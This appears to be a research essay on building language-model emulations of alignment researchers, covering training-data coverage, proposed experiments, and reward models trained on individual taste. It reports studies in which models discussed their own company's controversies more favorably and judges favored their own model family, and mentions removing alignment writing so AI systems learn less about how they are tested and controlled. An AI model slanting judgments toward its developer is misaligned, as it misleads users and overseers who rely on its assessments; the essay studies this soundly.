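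Kalai and Vempala showed that, under certain assumptions, a model with well-calibrated probabilities must produce false statements at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a high share of one-off facts has a benefit, because discoveries also have to come from what the model hasn't seen. When they trained models on data with more one-off facts, the models made more correct discoveries in materials science and genomics. Working out a researcher's unpublished opinion is a little like making a discovery, so a field full of unusual one-off views might lead a model to make more correct guesses about its members, along with more wrong ones. This is speculative, since their theory is about statements that are true or false, and a researcher's opinion can follow partly from her other views.

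Some people propose leaving alignment writing out of training data so that AI systems learn less about how researchers plan to test and control them. If the hypothesis is right, this would push an emulated alignment researcher's fallback down the scale. If a developer removed only alignment writing, the emulation would probably give a machine learning researcher's answers to questions the personal record doesn't cover, and it might rate our ability to turn AI off near 3 instead of near 1. If the developer also removed machine learning papers, the emulation would probably give the assistant's own views, or general internet opinion if a builder used the base model.

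The emulation could still repeat the contents of the researcher's supplied papers, but it would be worse at drawing conclusions from them, because papers in a small field often leave out arguments their readers already know. The companies that took this precaution would then have the models least suited to emulating alignment researchers, and a company that wanted both the precaution and good emulations would need separate models.

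### An experiment that could settle it

A good test needs models whose training data anyone can search, such as OLMo 2 or Pythia, and fields of very different sizes. Each small field should have a large neighbor, as alignment has machine learning and philosophy of physics has physics. Researchers would then privately survey members of every field with the same questions, which have to make sense to everyone. Examples could include whether governments should cap training runs, whether peer review works, and whether AI will do most of the field's research within twenty years.

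For each field and question, the researchers would count the relevant documents using a search like Kusuma and colleagues'. They would then ask a field-only persona the same questions many times, in both the base and post-trained versions of each model. Finally, they would measure how far its answers are from the empty persona's answers, the large neighbor's survey, the field's own survey, and the published views of the five authors who contributed the most text.

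The hypothesis predicts that as the document count rises, the answers will be closest first to the empty persona, then to the large neighbor, and then to the prolific authors. If the answers simply got closer to the field's own survey as coverage grew, the hypothesis would be wrong about thick coverage, and builders could worry much less about famous authors. If answers for fields with almost no coverage already resembled those of their large neighbors, it would be wrong about thin coverage.

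This comparison would still leave some doubt, because small fields differ from large ones in other ways. Their members might hold more unusual opinions, which would be harder to predict at any level of coverage. To rule this out, the researchers could train models that differ only in their data, as Tice and colleagues did. Each of those models cost about $35,000, so five similar ones would cost about $175,000.

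| Training data | What the hypothesis predicts for an emulated alignment researcher |
|---|---|
| Everything | A baseline somewhere on the scale |
| Alignment writing removed | Closer to machine learning researchers |
| Alignment and machine learning writing removed | Closer to house views or general opinion |
| Extra alignment writing, in the existing proportions | Closer to the most prolific authors |
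| Same amount of alignment writing, balanced across authors | Closer to the survey of alignment researchers |

The last model is the most informative because it would be trained on as much text about alignment as the baseline, but with fewer documents by the most prolific authors and repeated documents by everyone else. If its answers moved toward the survey results, the volume written by a few people must have been distorting the baseline. The researchers should also put any replacement text at the same point in training as the original. Tice and colleagues found that documents added near the end of pretraining changed their base models' behavior more than documents spread throughout, so a difference in timing could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of coverage.

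A much cheaper pilot is possible because Tice and colleagues released their models. Someone could ask the ordinary and filtered versions to answer as alignment researchers and see whether the filtered one's answers are closer to general opinion. Another option is to compare the eight small models that Su and colleagues used, which share a design but learned from web pages collected in different years, from 2017 to 2024. Alignment writing presumably grew a great deal over that period, so the later models should answer more like alignment's best-known authors. But writing about AI in general grew too, so a shift between years wouldn't prove much on its own.

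The models in either pilot would be far smaller than the ones people would use for emulation. A small model may fail to imitate an alignment researcher no matter what its data contain, so finding no difference in a pilot would be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

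## Changing the fallback, or having the emulation decline

A builder can change a model's fallback by using a base model, asking about the field instead of the person, supplying more material or training the model further. The builder can also have the emulation decline, which means marking an answer as not grounded in the researcher's record.

### Speaking through a base model

A base model has no house views, so using one is the surest way to keep them out. The builder writes the opening of a document in which the researcher would plausibly appear, such as an interview that starts with passages from her papers. The interviewer asks about compute caps, and the model writes her reply. The builder runs this a hundred times, and a person or another model sorts the replies into yes, no and undecided.

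When Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer as members of the public, base models did better than their post-trained versions, though often no better than assigning every option equal probability. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with named researchers. The base models available to outsiders are also much weaker than the best assistants. Developers haven't trained them to follow instructions, so telling one to keep to the record may have little effect.

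That leaves the document as the main way to control the fallback. Presenting the interview as a post on an alignment forum should help bring out the field's views. This is an inference, but anyone with a base model could test it in an afternoon.

### Asking an assistant what the field thinks

An assistant can often describe a group's opinions better than it can answer as a member of the group. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) explains this by comparing two distributions. The probabilities a model assigns to the answer options reflect what it would answer itself and tend to concentrate on one or two options. When asked how people would answer, the model gives percentages closer in shape to the real distribution of opinion.

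The builder asks the model what percentage of alignment researchers would support a compute cap, and it might answer 80%. A program then draws a yes with probability 0.8, and the emulation argues for whichever answer comes up. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model writes out 30 sampled answers in a row, but favors stated percentages because an earlier comparison had found them more accurate. Grief-Albert and colleagues left example percentages out of their prompts to avoid influencing the model's numbers. The post-trained models gave stable answers, so one run per question was enough.

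Drawing an answer at random makes the emulation less accurate about any one person. If 80% of the field would say yes, an emulation that always says yes matches a randomly chosen member 80% of the time. One that draws its answer matches 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But drawing preserves disagreement. Ten emulations that always gave the majority view would support the cap ten to zero, while ten that drew their answers would split eight to two on average. A builder who wants a single best guess should report the percentage instead of drawing.

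Drawing each answer separately can also give the emulation a combination of views that no real researcher holds. Suppose 60% of the field supports a compute cap, and the same 60% supports a pause in training the largest models. With separate draws, the emulation will support one policy and oppose the other 48% of the time. The builder can avoid this by drawing the answer on caps first, then asking what percentage of people with that view would support a pause.

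This method's measured successes are mostly with the general public, and a model's training data includes many polls of the public. On alignment, the stated percentages may reflect what people in the field write and miss what they privately believe.

### Supplying the field's surveys and papers

If the builder doubts the model's knowledge of a field, they can put evidence about the field in the prompt. When a survey has asked the same question, the model only has to look up the result. More often, the survey asked a related question. For example, Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers about pausing or slowing AI development, so the model would still have to work out what their answers imply for compute caps.

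Papers seem to help less. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists with recent preprints, who rated AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers. They rated each hypothesis on its novelty, its feasibility, the chance that it was true, and their willingness to adopt it. The team then gave three models the same instructions and rating scale. The model that searched the literature agreed best with the scientists, but no correlation was above 0.35, or about 12% of the variance.

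Bao and colleagues also tried giving the models each scientist's own ideas as a persona. This usually helped a little, but it made no significant difference to the model that searched the literature. It made that model's novelty ratings less accurate when the retrieved papers and the persona conflicted over what counts as new. An emulated researcher could face the same conflict, so a builder should probably label which passages are hers and which only describe her field, and tell the model which to prefer.

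Even when the models were given evidence, their ratings still clustered in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

### Training on the researcher's own ratings

The most laborious way to change the fallback is to collect more of the researcher's judgments and train a model on them, so that it falls back on something closer to her own taste. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for research ideas in *TIGER*. (They are a different team from the one that built a test from the papers of 217 AI researchers.) Five language models wrote 2,000 ideas in response to 400 requests that people had submitted to an idea-generation service. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale. Three language models also rated them, so only two of the study's five "researchers" are human.

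For each rater, the team trained a reward model, which predicts how much that rater would like an idea. They then used the reward model to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write ideas. For each request, the small model wrote eight ideas, and another model rewrote them in neutral language so that persuasive wording couldn't earn extra points. Each idea then received a score:

reward = predicted liking − penalties for poor quality, wrong format and excessive length

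Training made the small model more likely to write ideas like those that scored above the average of their group of eight.

The team then showed each rater pairs of ideas without saying which model had written them. One idea came from the small model trained for that rater, and the other from GPT-4.1, a larger but fairly old OpenAI model. One PhD researcher preferred the small model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since 60 coin flips would give at least 36 heads about 8% of the time. The three language models that served as raters preferred the ideas from the small models trained for them in 57% to 68% of 76 pairs each.

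The reward models' accuracy is better evidence of whether TIGER learned one person's taste. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two ideas a PhD researcher had rated higher.

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Correct for PhD researcher 1 | Correct for PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
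| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Training on a person's own ratings worked best in both cases, but it beat training on the other person's by only 1.9 and 5.3 points. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to both people, and could be the taste of their field or the way people rate ideas in general. The language models' ratings were a much poorer substitute, but the reward models trained on them also received different input (a literature review), which may explain part of the gap.

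Testing whether the gain was personal would require asking each PhD researcher to choose between the small model trained for them and the one trained for the other researcher. The team ran that test only with language models as raters, which preferred an idea written for a different rater in 3% to 37% of pairs. In another test, GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full system to a version without the reward model in 67% of pairs and to a version without the general quality penalties in 91%, so for that rater at least, general standards contributed more than individual taste.

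Rating 2,000 ideas at one a minute would take more than 33 hours, which few senior researchers would agree to. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked for much less. Each of seven researchers on quantum algorithms compared 15 pairs of proposals. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and learns how much the research community as a whole values each one. It then adjusts these weights for the individual:

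individual weights = community weights + personal adjustment

Without any feedback, the personal adjustment is zero, so the system falls back on the community's preference by design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the community gives novelty a weight of 0.5 and generality 0.3, and that proposal A beats proposal B by two points on novelty and loses by two on generality. The community's score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.4, which favors A. If the researcher's comparisons shift the weights to 0.3 and 0.5, the score becomes −0.4, which favors B. The system can also add rules for preferences that fixed weights can't capture. Fan and colleagues report that 15 comparisons were enough to recover opposite preferences on the same pairs, although they tested only seven people in one specialty.

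A builder with no ratings from the researcher could still train a model on ratings from others in her field. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on ratings from the scientists in their study. Given two hypotheses rated by the same biologist, it picked the one the biologist considered more novel 69% of the time. The best existing reward model they tested did so 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. For comparison, conference peer reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time.

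All of these results concern research ideas. A builder could collect ratings of statements about AI policy in the same way, but nobody seems to have trained an emulated alignment researcher like this.

### Having the emulation decline

The simplest way to make an emulation decline is to tell it to. *DeepConnect* instructs its simulated researcher to use only the supplied publications and to acknowledge when a topic is outside the person's documented expertise. For this to work, the model must detect that the record doesn't cover a topic and then decline to answer. *CHARM* (2026), a test of models playing fictional characters, scores these two abilities separately, because a model can recognize the limits of what a character knows and still answer questions beyond them.

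*Staying In Character* (2026) shows how to measure whether an emulation declines when it should. It contains 4,386 multiple-choice questions about characters from eight novels, and each includes the option that the character can't answer from their own knowledge. The character should know the answer to 2,442 of the questions and should decline the other 1,944. A test for emulated researchers also needs answerable questions, because without them an emulation that declined everything would get a perfect score. The line between the two kinds of question would be less clear than in a novel, since a researcher's record can make an opinion more or less likely without settling it.

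A rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgment is to ask the question again without the personal record and flag any answer that stays the same. But simply deleting the record would be a mistake, because its style alone can change the answer. In the earlier invented example, the style of the researcher's papers raised the chance of a yes on compute caps from 0.26 to 0.53. Deleting the papers would change the answer, so it wouldn't be flagged, even though the change didn't come from her views.

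The tester should therefore replace her papers with equally long papers by colleagues in the same field, and remove her name in case the model remembers her from pretraining. If the chance of a yes stays near 0.53, the answer isn't grounded in her record. *PersEvalBench (2026)* used a similar control on language models that judge whether a reply properly uses what a person has said before. Removing the relevant parts of the person's history made the judges reject most of the good replies, while removing the same amount of unrelated history made almost no difference.

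The tester should replace the whole record at once. *Beyond Recall* (2026) swapped single sentences in 16 descriptions of people for neutral filler of the same length and found no effect, probably because other sentences in the description carried the same information. Some of the differences that appeared were random variation between runs. With 50 runs of each version and answers near an even split, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1, so a gap of less than 0.2 could easily be chance. With 200 runs of each, the tester could detect a gap of about 0.1.

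The rule fails when a researcher agrees with the default. Suppose she has written a post arguing for compute caps, and 80% of her field supports them. Her post should raise the estimated probability that she supports caps from 80% to nearly 100%. But post-training makes a model's answers less varied, so the emulation may support caps in 98% of runs whether it has her writing or her colleagues'. The rule then flags an answer she has given in public.

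One remedy is to have the model quote the passage that settles the question and have a person check it. Another is to edit the researcher's post so that it argues against caps, then ask again. If the emulation switches to no, it was using the record. Combining the rule with the search for a passage gives four cases.

| Does the answer change with colleagues' papers? | Does a passage in her record settle the question? | What to tell the reader |
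|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | This is her stated view |
| No | Yes | This is her stated view, and the default is the same |
| Yes | No | This is an inference from her other work and may be wrong |
| No | No | Her record doesn't settle this |

An inferred answer needs care, because it may only imitate her past work. Such an answer would still pass the rule, since the emulation would have imitated something else if it had been given her colleagues' papers instead.

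A flagged answer can still be useful if the emulation adds what it expects from her field, for example that about 80% of alignment researchers would support a cap. Better still, someone could ask her and add the reply to the record. A few papers on the topic help, but they don't replace her answer. When Gu and colleagues, who tested models on 217 AI researchers, gave GPT-5.1 an author's other papers on the new topic instead of papers on earlier topics, the share of outputs that PhD students judged to be simple imitation fell from 51% to 26%, but the share they judged successful rose only from 2% to 4%.

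### Which fallback to choose

For most questions put to an emulated alignment researcher, field consensus is the best of the three fallbacks, mainly because a tester can check it against a survey. If the model has the field wrong, the builder can supply the correct figures. Nobody can easily check a model's impression of general internet opinion, and that opinion is of little use on a technical question, since most people who post online have never thought about interpretability. It is relevant to how the public would react to a policy, but that question doesn't call for an emulated researcher.

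House views are the riskiest fallback when the emulation has to judge an AI from the company that trained the emulating model. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favorably than other companies', even though several of these companies have published commitments to neutrality. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

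The effects were modest. On a scale where 1 would mean only favorable answers about a model's own company and only unfavorable ones about the others, xAI's models scored 0.15. No usable model would come close to 1, so the figure makes the bias look smaller than it is. The models were answering as themselves, and an emulation of a researcher with a strong record of criticizing the company might resist the bias, but if the record doesn't mention the company, the emulation has nothing to counter it with.

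Other tests of favoritism give mixed results. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), three models judging other models' answers favored those from their own family by an average of 9 to 11 percentage points relative to control judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text in data from an earlier experiment, and attributes the pattern in that data to a general preference for model-written text. In *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 didn't change their estimates of the chance that language models would lead to AGI by 2035 when a post on the subject was tagged with OpenAI's name.

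A company that wants emulated researchers to review its own safety plan should therefore run them on another developer's model, or preferably on several. This would remove any bias toward the company, but not the views that assistants from different companies share.

### Does fidelity matter?

Someone might object that none of this effort is worthwhile, because good research doesn't depend on imitating any particular person. The best evidence for this comes from a study that Anthropic's alignment blog published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built AI agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training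 the model, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They started 30 runs from these ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs performed about equally well. On all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favors the agents, who could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. But if starting from real researchers' ideas makes no difference, it seems pointless to worry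 about whether an emulation's ideas are the ones the researcher would have had.

This argument is weak because every task had a measurable score. An agent that started from a poor idea found out within the hour and could drop it after a fair try, so the starting point hardly mattered. But if someone asks an emulation whether governments should cap compute, and it gives the assistant's view in place of the researcher's, there is no benchmark to show the error. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also note that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help, because the agents in both sets of runs had read the same literature.

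That literature strongly influenced the agents' methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed the approach of one 2023 paper, and for power seeking, 95% used the same general technique. In a single test run, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents were in effect falling back on the field's best-known methods, which worked well because they suited the benchmarks. If the field's usual approach is wrong, an accurate emulation of a researcher who rejects it could be more useful than another agent that follows it.

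Even then, there may be easier ways to get unusual ideas. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that could use only methods another model judged to be novel. The agents' winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas, and matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks. On a broader test of the models' behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

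The objection therefore holds for some uses of emulation. A company looking for a better way to reduce sycophancy probably doesn't need to imitate anyone. Fidelity matters when the goal is to learn what a particular expert would think, for example about whether the company's benchmarks measure the right thing.
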